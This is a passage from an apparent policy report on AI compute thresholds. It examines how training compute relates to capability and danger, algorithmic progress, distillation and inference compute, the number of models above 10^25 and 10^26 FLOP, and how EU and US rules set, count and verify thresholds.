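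| Training compute | Models | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0.6 |
| Below 10^24 FLOP | 6 | −0.4 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 9 | 0.2 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 5 | 0.8 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, without Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 0.2 |

The groups are tiny and some of the compute figures are rough, so the exact correlations mean little, but much of the overall correlation of 0.6 comes from the gap between the smallest and largest models. Within the middle group, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42 percent with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while Llama 3 70B scored 38 percent with almost eight times as much compute. The high correlation in the top group depends on one model.

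Epoch AI similarly cautions that the range of models that took each test has a large effect on the correlations it found between tests. The median correlation was 0.68 between tests in the same category and 0.79 between tests in different categories, the reverse of what one would expect.

A threshold has to tell apart models trained with similar amounts of compute, but these can differ widely in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as models at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much compute, after allowing for who built each model and when. If the same spread held for larger models, an efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26. That range includes both legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

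A compute threshold gives more reassurance about models far below it than about models just below it. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. At any given time, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP is very likely to be much weaker than the models above the threshold, because even an unusually efficient design would not make up a factor of a thousand. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily be stronger than several of the models above the threshold, but the law treats it the same way as the 10^22 FLOP model.

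### Test scores and dangerous abilities

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether tests that developers present as measures of safety actually measure general capability. One was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They had compute estimates for 21 of their 26 chat models and calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. Hazardous knowledge correlated with compute at 0.91 in biology, 0.83 in chemistry and 0.86 in cybersecurity. (They report these as negative numbers because their scoring counts ignorance as safe.) These correlations were higher than the 0.77 between compute and scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

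These correlations are high, but the models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from half a billion parameters to 70 billion or more, so range restriction applies here too. The questions also test only what a model knows, and an attacker needs more than knowledge. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found in 2025 that most of the models it covered were already above its threshold for knowledge of dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). A test of facts can't distinguish dangerous models from the rest once nearly all of them know the facts.

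Long tasks are closer to what a real attack involves. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability scale to the logarithm of this horizon, using about 60 percent of the models that METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The scale accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the horizon. Single tests usually did worse, and scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, gave worse predictions than using no test at all.

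Taken together, the two results of Ho and colleagues imply that ten times more training compute goes with tasks roughly four times longer. That figure uses their average slope. Their lowest slope gives about three, and their highest gives between five and six. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compares METR's horizons directly with Epoch AI's compute estimates and arrives at about five. The post probably attributes to compute some of the gains from better methods, because the models with more compute also tended to be newer.

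The agreement gives some support to compute thresholds, although METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work. A model that can work for hours on a program may also be able to work for hours on breaking into a computer system, but neither study tested that.

The data also underrepresent the most capable models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer, because they had no figures for that computation. Denain had no compute estimate for o1, an early reasoning model. Epoch AI says compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Yet Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The measured relationship between compute and ability therefore comes mainly from models that were not the most capable of their time, or that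 no longer are.

### Specialised biological models

All the correlations so far come from language models. Some biological models learn instead from sequences, such as the amino acids in a protein or the bases in DNA, and can help predict what a sequence does or design a new one. They do not need to learn English, law and programming as well, so they can be very good at their one subject with far less compute.

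Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting to the government. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a separate threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order did not explain how its drafters chose 10^23, but the formula 6ND shows why a lower number makes sense. A protein model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is just above the separate threshold and roughly an eight-hundredth of the general one. A single threshold at 10^26 would have missed it, and one low enough to include it would also have included Llama 2 70B and many other ordinary chatbots.

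One weakness of compute thresholds, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, is that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only for general-purpose models. They accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and would leave part of that problem to other regulations.

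A separate threshold for biological models corrects for the difference in scale, but it still assumes that compute tracks danger among those models, and there is little evidence for or against this. Two biological models could use the same compute even though one was trained on plant enzymes and the other on viruses that infect humans. Their training data would probably be a better guide to the danger than their compute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* did not test general biological models or language models that operate specialised biological tools, citing limits in its methods. Such combinations of models and tools are a problem for any compute threshold, because a chatbot below the general threshold could help a novice use a biological model below the separate one, and the pair might be more dangerous than either alone.

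### Dangerous abilities and harm

Very few studies examine whether a model's abilities lead to harm, and much of what determines this has no obvious connection with compute. One example is how well a model resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to make it ignore its safety training. Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak and found correlations between compute and resistance of −0.09 to −0.23, which they count as low. Larger models knew more about weapons and were no better at refusing to share that knowledge. The California report adds that compute does not measure how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it.

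Each weak link also lowers the overall correlation between compute and harm. Suppose that loss tracks compute with a correlation of 0.95 and that each of the three later links has a correlation of 0.8. If the errors at each link are independent, the overall correlation is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.49. In the earlier illustration, a threshold with a correlation of 0.5 missed 64 of the 100 dangerous systems. The 0.8s are guesses, and no measurement exists to replace the guess for the last link. Uplift studies could provide part of that measurement, but each usually covers too few models to show a trend with compute. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues report that even expert estimates of how much AI would help at each stage are still missing.

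## Why does a fixed compute threshold exclude less danger over time?

A legal compute threshold is a fixed number of operations, but the training compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. A threshold that once excluded a dangerous ability may therefore stop doing so. Part of the fall comes from better training methods. The rest comes from computation that developers do after pre-training, on other models, or while the finished model is running, and official totals leave out much of this.

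### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given ability with less training compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes F₀ operations today will take

F(t) = F₀ / g^t

after t years. *The Closing Window* (2026), which covers how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60.

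The estimate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It uses a scaling law that relates loss to parameters and data, and treats better methods as if they increased both. A model with N parameters built t years after the starting date counts as having N × exp(αt) parameters. Its dataset is scaled up in the same way at a separate rate, and the researchers fit both rates to the recorded losses of real models. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training. Ho has since called potentially devastating the criticism that the study assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

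Ho and colleagues used a different method with their scale of general capability. They wrote a model's capability C as

C = k ln F + b

where F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The three generations of Llama gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. A small error in k changes this result a great deal, because k divides the exponent. The first two generations of Llama give factors of 5 and 4 and the third gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

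By the same figures, capability still rises by about 0.3 units a year when compute is held constant. The best model just below a fixed threshold would therefore improve by 1.05 units, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on this scale, about every three and a half years. Across the range that Ho and colleagues give, that improvement would take between about two and ten years.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of scores on an index that averages ten tests, MIRI listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. For the following year, MIRI forecast a factor of about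 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

The lines range from a factor of 2 a year at one score to 30,000 at another. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used compute inefficiently. Removing both models lowered the estimate from 60 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still apply. Developers may increasingly train their models to do well on tests, and later models more often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute out of training. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026.

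These studies partly disagree because they measure different things. MIRI asks how soon other developers can match an ability that someone has already reached, and those developers may learn from the first model's outputs. Ho and colleagues try to exclude gains made that way. MIRI's question is more relevant to a threshold, because the threshold misses any dangerous model trained with less compute, however its developer produced it.

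Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Ho, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three lower estimates of about 3 to 4, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The table shows what the main figures imply for an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

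| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1 year | 4 years |
| 16-fold | Catching up, median | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | Catching up, weighted average | Under 7 months | 2.2 years |

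An A100 chip running at peak speed performs about 10^22 operations in a year, so the last column is the time until one such chip could train the model in a year. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before that, developers could train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

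The last column assumes that progress continues at the same rate through four factors of ten, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two changes. These were the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between parameters and data. Both help large models more than small ones. A modern Transformer needs about 6 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, it needs more than 20,000 times less.

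On this account, much of the measured progress came from building bigger models with a few good ideas, and progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. Ho gives the argument some weight but points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. He also notes that models improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains that more easily and may account for most of the progress in general. Tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3's methods a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not very different.

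### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers had long used it to make chatbots polite and helpful. In about September 2024, they also began using it to train models to reason through hard problems, and small amounts of compute produced large gains.

Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored 10 percent on a mathematics competition when this stage began and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. The stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, against 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI believes that o1 was GPT-4o with extra training that used less than a tenth of the original compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Epoch AI also thinks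 that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the score very little. But part of the gain came from the extra computation o1 uses on each answer.

A total in FLOP counts every operation equally, so it understates the ability of a model whose later training was unusually productive. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks, such as programming. OpenAI has not published either model's total. Epoch AI estimates that new techniques for later training let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training achieves what used to take $200 million, with $2 million of later training in both cases.

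Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice mostly to commercial reasons. Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more specially prepared data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. GPT-5 also used less computation than GPT-4.5 only in its final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation overall, including experiments that a compute threshold doesn't count.

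GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than about three times GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, these models used less than roughly 6 × 10^25. They would have exceeded the EU's threshold but not a threshold of 10^26. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but some of the resulting models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their rivals.

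The tenfold saving may happen only once, though, rather than every year. Compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and in September 2025 Epoch AI expected that pace to last little more than another year, because the later stages would by then make up much of the total training compute. It therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A threshold would then recover some of its value if it counted all stages, but not if it counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed when later stages added about 1 percent.

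### Distillation and other uncounted computation

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, can save a great deal of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count only the smaller model's training, although the larger model's training largely determines what the smaller model can learn.

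Other contributions are also hard to count. Developers use existing models to write training data, and for Microsoft's phi-4 this took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU's rules count that compute, but the revoked US order did not. Neither covers the training of reward models, the separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. A regulator could extend the definition to all of these, but would still not know how much each operation contributes to ability. For this reason Epoch AI doubts that periodic changes to the threshold would be enough. Such changes could correct for steady progress in pre-training, but not for a change in which kinds of computation matter.

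Distillation can use less training compute to produce a model about as capable as a larger one, but any ability it passes on must first appear in the larger model. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities in general to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. A threshold may therefore still catch the first model with a dangerous ability, even if it misses later, smaller copies. GPT-5 is a reason for caution, because it shows that the best model need not be the largest.

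### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer or by producing many candidate answers and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* how much training compute can be replaced with inference compute.

| Type of task | Increase in inference compute per request | Equivalent increase in training compute |
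|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Mathematics and programming | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Both rows start from the standard amount of inference compute for a model of the given size. The estimates come from a 2023 analysis, published before developers trained models specifically to reason at length, so the rates may now be different. Pistillo and Villalobos also caution that the rates vary from task to task.

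Even at these rates, the exchange is expensive. A thousandfold increase in the cost of every answer would ruin most commercial services, and Pistillo and Villalobos think this makes the problem less worrying than it first appears. But the expense matters less to someone who needs only one answer. A criminal might well spend $1,000 to find one valuable flaw in a bank's software.

A training threshold also applies to a model only once, when its developer adds up the training compute. An exempted model can later gain abilities if its owner or users give it more inference compute, or tools such as a web browser and a programming environment. Epoch AI points out that o3 does significantly better with tools than without them, on the same training compute.

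*Beyond Training* compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code of practice, and found that none imposes any duty based on inference compute. The sample is small, and only the EU's threshold is in force.

### How soon abilities spread

The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, is one measure of how long only a few developers control a new ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that once a frontier model first shows an ability, people will probably be able to run an unrestricted model with the same ability on a personal computer within a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

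These lags differ from the time an ability takes to fall below a compute threshold, because an open-weight model may itself be above the threshold, as Llama 3.1 405B is in the EU. But models that fit on a personal computer usually take much less compute to train. One with 30 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. If such models do match the frontier within a year, the threshold gives governments and likely targets some months to prepare between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first exempt model with the same ability. Software companies could use those months to repair flaws that a cyberattack would exploit, but a few months might be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen.

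Test scores may make the lag look shorter than it is, since a small model can do well on familiar tests and still fail at long or unusual tasks.

### More models above the threshold

Algorithmic progress increases misses, and growth in computing power increases the number of models above the threshold, many of which may be harmless. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that number. They projected the world's total computation for AI, which grew about fourfold a year in the median projection, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release. They then divided this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions and got the following totals, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

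| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The first row agrees well with a count of 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. There were about 30 by April 2025, and an Epoch AI tally, apparently from the middle of that year, lists 33. These counts are consistent with the forecast but are too early to test the steeper growth it predicts for later years. Epoch AI also projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's, but the two projections are not independent because they draw on the same database.

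The database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or expensive to train. As training with 10^25 FLOP becomes ordinary, more models above that threshold will go unrecorded, so the forecasts are probably too low. EU law could still cover fewer models than forecast, because some will never be sold in the EU, or more, because the rules may also apply to companies that modify an existing model.

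The median forecast is that 27 models will exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028, and three will exceed 10^28. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then have used a thousandth of the compute of the largest ones. A regulator using a 10^25 threshold would have to handle well over a hundred models, most of them unremarkable for their time, while a distilled or unusually efficient model just below the threshold might be more dangerous than many of those above it.

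### Should the threshold move up, down or with the frontier?

These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. *The Closing Window* argues that it must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold but has no formula for doing so.

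The disagreement is partly about whether danger is absolute or relative. A novice who wants a model's guidance in making a known pathogen needs the same help in 2028 as in 2024, however much other models have improved. For that danger, the threshold should fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute. Other harms depend more on how a model compares with other models. A model that finds software flaws is less useful to an attacker if defenders have already used a better one to find and repair the same flaws. If most dangers are like that, older frontier models become less worrying with time and the threshold can rise.

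The disagreement is also about how many false alarms a regulator can manage. If 10^25 FLOP was the right threshold for some ability at the end of 2023, by the end of 2026 it should be about 4 × 10^23 with threefold yearly progress, or 5 × 10^22 with sixfold progress. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 at the end of 2024. Lowering the threshold to keep up with the ability would soon bring in university projects and small companies, and checking them all would take a far larger agency. Kumar and Manning suggest either expanding regulators' capacity and making the duties lighter for less risky models, or excluding some models altogether.

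They also examine a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one covering any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent intervals from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a number, and would spend its time on the models most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before.

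A relative threshold, however, weakens faster as a bound on danger than a fixed one. If methods improve sixfold a year, the best model just below a fixed threshold improves as much each year as it would with six times more compute. If the largest training run also grows 4.5-fold a year, a relative threshold rises by the same factor, and the best model just below it improves as much as it would with 27 times more compute. Models that needed scrutiny one year would be exempt the next, with the same abilities. Kumar and Manning therefore base the choice between the two thresholds on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute amount of training compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

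## Should a compute threshold trigger scrutiny or set a limit?

A compute threshold used as a filter determines which models someone must examine, and what happens next depends on the results. Used as a cap, it determines which models anyone may train. Errors are more serious under a cap. If a dangerous model falls below a filter, users, researchers or the regulator may still notice the danger in some other way. Under a cap, a low compute total is enough for permission to train, so every dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a failure of the scheme. False alarms also do more harm under a cap, because nobody gets to use the harmless model, whereas a filter only requires its developer to complete some tests and paperwork.

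### The case for a filter

Heim and Koessler start from the general rule that duties should be less burdensome and easier to reverse when the proxy that triggers them is cruder. Training compute is a very crude proxy, so crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which lasting safeguards the model needs. If the tests show no cause for concern, the developer should be free to drop any precautions it took before training, such as protection against theft.

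A first filter has to use something a regulator can know early and with little effort, which rules out the proxies that track danger more closely. Compute also tracks cost. Because 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million, a threshold at that level leaves out universities and small companies without an exemption. This advantage fades, because the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $7 million after seven years.

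The EU already regulates websites in a similar way. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess the risks they pose to society. Having that many users is a reason to examine a platform, even though it doesn't make the platform harmful. Heim and Koessler would also keep compute out of most AI regulation. They would use other rules to deal with unfair hiring tools and breaches of copyright, which do harm however much computation went into the model.

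*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece in the AI news publication Transformer, argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to require tests for dangerous abilities on every new model. That would mean thousands of evaluations, most of them on harmless models, and only the largest companies could easily afford them.

To see the trade-off, suppose that 10 of 1,000 new models are dangerous. The threshold flags 50 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, and tests detect a dangerous model 90 percent of the time.

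| Approach (illustrative) | Evaluations | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then test | 50 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Filter that flags only 5 of the 10, then test | 50 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Compared with testing every model, the good filter saves 950 evaluations but misses an average of 0.9 additional dangerous models. Testing everything thus takes more than 1,000 extra evaluations for each additional dangerous model caught. If each evaluation cost $100,000, that would come to about $106 million, which would be a heavy burden on small companies but small compared with the damage a successful biological attack could do. Whether the saving is worth it therefore depends on how much harm the missed model could cause.

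The example also overstates how well compute identifies dangerous systems. In the earlier illustration, which has the same proportions, missing only one dangerous system in ten would require a correlation between 0.8 and 0.95. With the weaker correlation that researchers found between compute and exam scores, the result would be closer to the last row. Better tests wouldn't help, because nobody would run them on the models that the filter missed. Random checks would help very little. Even with the good filter, testing 50 of the 950 exempt models at random would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of finding the one dangerous model.

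Transformer's argument requires less than this, however. It concerns abilities that no model has yet, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon, so the filter only has to catch the first dangerous model. According to the piece, new abilities should appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If tests find nothing dangerous at one level, regulators can raise the threshold to the next. This works as an early warning, but the piece explicitly sets aside smaller models that acquire the same ability later.

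### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute is good enough even for triggering scrutiny. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is shifting, and part of her evidence is that smaller models increasingly outperform larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 percent as many parameters.

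Comparisons of this kind are weaker evidence than they seem, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. By the formula 6ND, where N is parameters and D is tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. One with 176 billion parameters and half a trillion tokens takes only 5.3 × 10^23. A small model that beats a larger one may therefore have used more compute. Direct measurements of efficiency, which show large differences, are better evidence for Hooker's point.

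She also objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. The harms that grow with scale, such as toxic text and leaks of personal data, already occur in much smaller models. She argues that fixed thresholds work well for stable quantities such as birth weight or blood alcohol, but that the distribution of compute across AI models is highly skewed and shifts every year. The shifting is the bigger problem, since a fixed threshold can still work on a skewed distribution if it is stable.

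Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds do, because crossing one mainly leads to reports and tests. They also give a rationale for the numbers. In 2024, a threshold of 10^26 lay above every known model, so it would apply to models whose abilities nobody had yet seen. A threshold of 10^25 covered the best existing models, which might already show early signs of danger. A threshold of 10^24 would have left a wide margin of safety but covered many harmless models. This rationale explains why a regulator might set a threshold near the compute used to train the largest models of its day, but it doesn't show that models below the threshold are safe.

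Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, answer Hooker point by point in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They accept that small models will come to match larger ones, but reply that the EU's AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, so the threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model. This is a fair defence of the Act, but the Commission still has to find out which small models are dangerous.

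The two sides are closer on the shifting relationship than they seem, because both would update the threshold over time. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to pick out the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models. Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would review the number continually. They prefer 10^26 in the EU for now because 10^25 takes in too many older models.

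The remaining disagreement is over how to rank models. Hooker wants an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for the dangers that worry the government. Such an index would probably track danger better than compute does. But part of it could be measured only after training, too late to decide how well a developer must guard a model during training. Someone would also have to score every model to rank them. An index therefore seems most useful as a second filter, applied at release to models that the compute threshold let through.

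The expert group that advised California's governor in 2025 also wanted other measures alongside compute, which it accepted only as a first screen. It would choose measures to suit the rule's purpose, such as test results if the worry is misuse, or the number of users if the worry is disruption from wide adoption. It thought laws should let regulators change both the threshold and the measure itself. But it saw a danger in measures that outsiders can't check. Citing New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, it warned that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

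### How thresholds work in law

The EU's threshold creates a presumption that the developer or the Commission can overturn. According to Heim and Koessler, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, training data, abilities and number of users.

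The table compares the EU's rule with two early American ones, neither of which is in force.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it requires | Flexibility | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Developers can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models or change the number | Duties apply since August 2025 |
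| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports on training plans, security measures and safety test results | The Secretary of Commerce could change the conditions | Revoked |
| California's SB 1047 | Training compute and a training cost of $100 million | Tests for dangerous abilities | Some versions also covered models with similar abilities | Vetoed in 2024 |

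The American order did not itself require companies to test their models or secure them. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to push companies to do both, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. The EU's Act does require developers to reduce the risks. Heim and Koessler think this is compatible with using the threshold as a filter, so long as the detailed rules base the safeguards on test results.

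The Act also uses a fixed number to identify a changing group of models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because the most advanced models change every few months, Heim and Koessler read the Act as requiring the number to change with them, but it stays fixed until the Commission updates it.

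Developers may also find it hard to overturn the presumption before training, when they most want to. Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer notify the Commission once it has settled the model's design and committed the computers, usually days or a couple of weeks before training begins. There is no model to test yet, so the developer can only compare its plans with existing models. This early timing makes compute useful for imposing precautions, but it also makes a false alarm hard to correct.

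### Which operations count

A developer near the threshold has good reason to care which operations the regulator counts. When Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, developers were not yet putting much compute into training models to reason. A year later, Erben and colleagues proposed counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters. They admit they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

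Erben and colleagues count computation towards a model's total if it serves only that model. If a large "teacher" model gives a smaller one feedback during training, the computation spent running the teacher counts, because the feedback is of no use to any other model, but the teacher's own earlier training does not. The computation spent generating artificial training texts does not count either, because a developer can reuse them for other models, as it can with texts written by people. An auditor would also struggle to tell which texts in a dataset came from a model. Erben and colleagues recognise that this exclusion is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's recital, which counts the generation of artificial data.

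The next table applies all three definitions to an imaginary model, in units of 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold is 10 in these units.

| Computation (illustrative) | Pre-training only | Erben and colleagues | AI Act recital, read broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | Not counted | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Running a teacher model | Not counted | 1 | 1 |
| Writing reusable artificial data | Not counted | Not counted | 2 |
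| Total | 8 | 10.5 | 12.5 |

The model is exempt under the first definition and covered under the other two.

Counting compute is even harder for combined models. If a developer joins ten trained models into one, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest, because joining models does not usually create new abilities. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP before any further training, although the developer had used ten times as much. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide computation this way, but they see no evidence that this is common and would revisit the rule if that changed.

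### Checking what developers declare

Erben and colleagues would require two estimates of every declared total, one from the formula 6ND and one from the hardware. The hardware estimate depends on the share of peak speed the chips reached, typically between 20 and 60 percent for language models.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak speed, the declared total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 67 days, a plausible length for such a run. If Meta had instead declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, the same cluster would have needed only 16 days. A regulator who knew that the cluster had been busy for two months would have reason to question the declared figure.

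Such a comparison can expose large discrepancies but not small ones. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when everyone is honest, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. A model declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used nearly twice as much, putting it well above the threshold, without the discrepancy standing out. A developer could also falsify the inputs to both estimates so that they agree.

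Companies that rent out computers could provide independent evidence, since they already record customers' use for billing. Their records would show the maximum computation a customer could have used for training, but not always the actual amount. A developer could still split its training among several providers, and some developers belong to the same company as their provider. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need the cooperation of other governments or of the companies.

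A regulator also has to find training runs that nobody has declared. Erben and colleagues suggest making cloud companies identify their large customers, as banks must, keeping a register of large clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. Proposed chips that keep a tamper-resistant log of their work would give much stronger assurance, but the technology is not yet available.

They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Honest developers differ so much in efficiency that such performance would rarely prove under-reporting. But if the developer is honest, the model is unusually efficient, and a compute threshold misses models of that kind. The regulator should therefore want to examine the model in either case. The Commission could also use the same search to find small models to consider designating.

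### Effective compute

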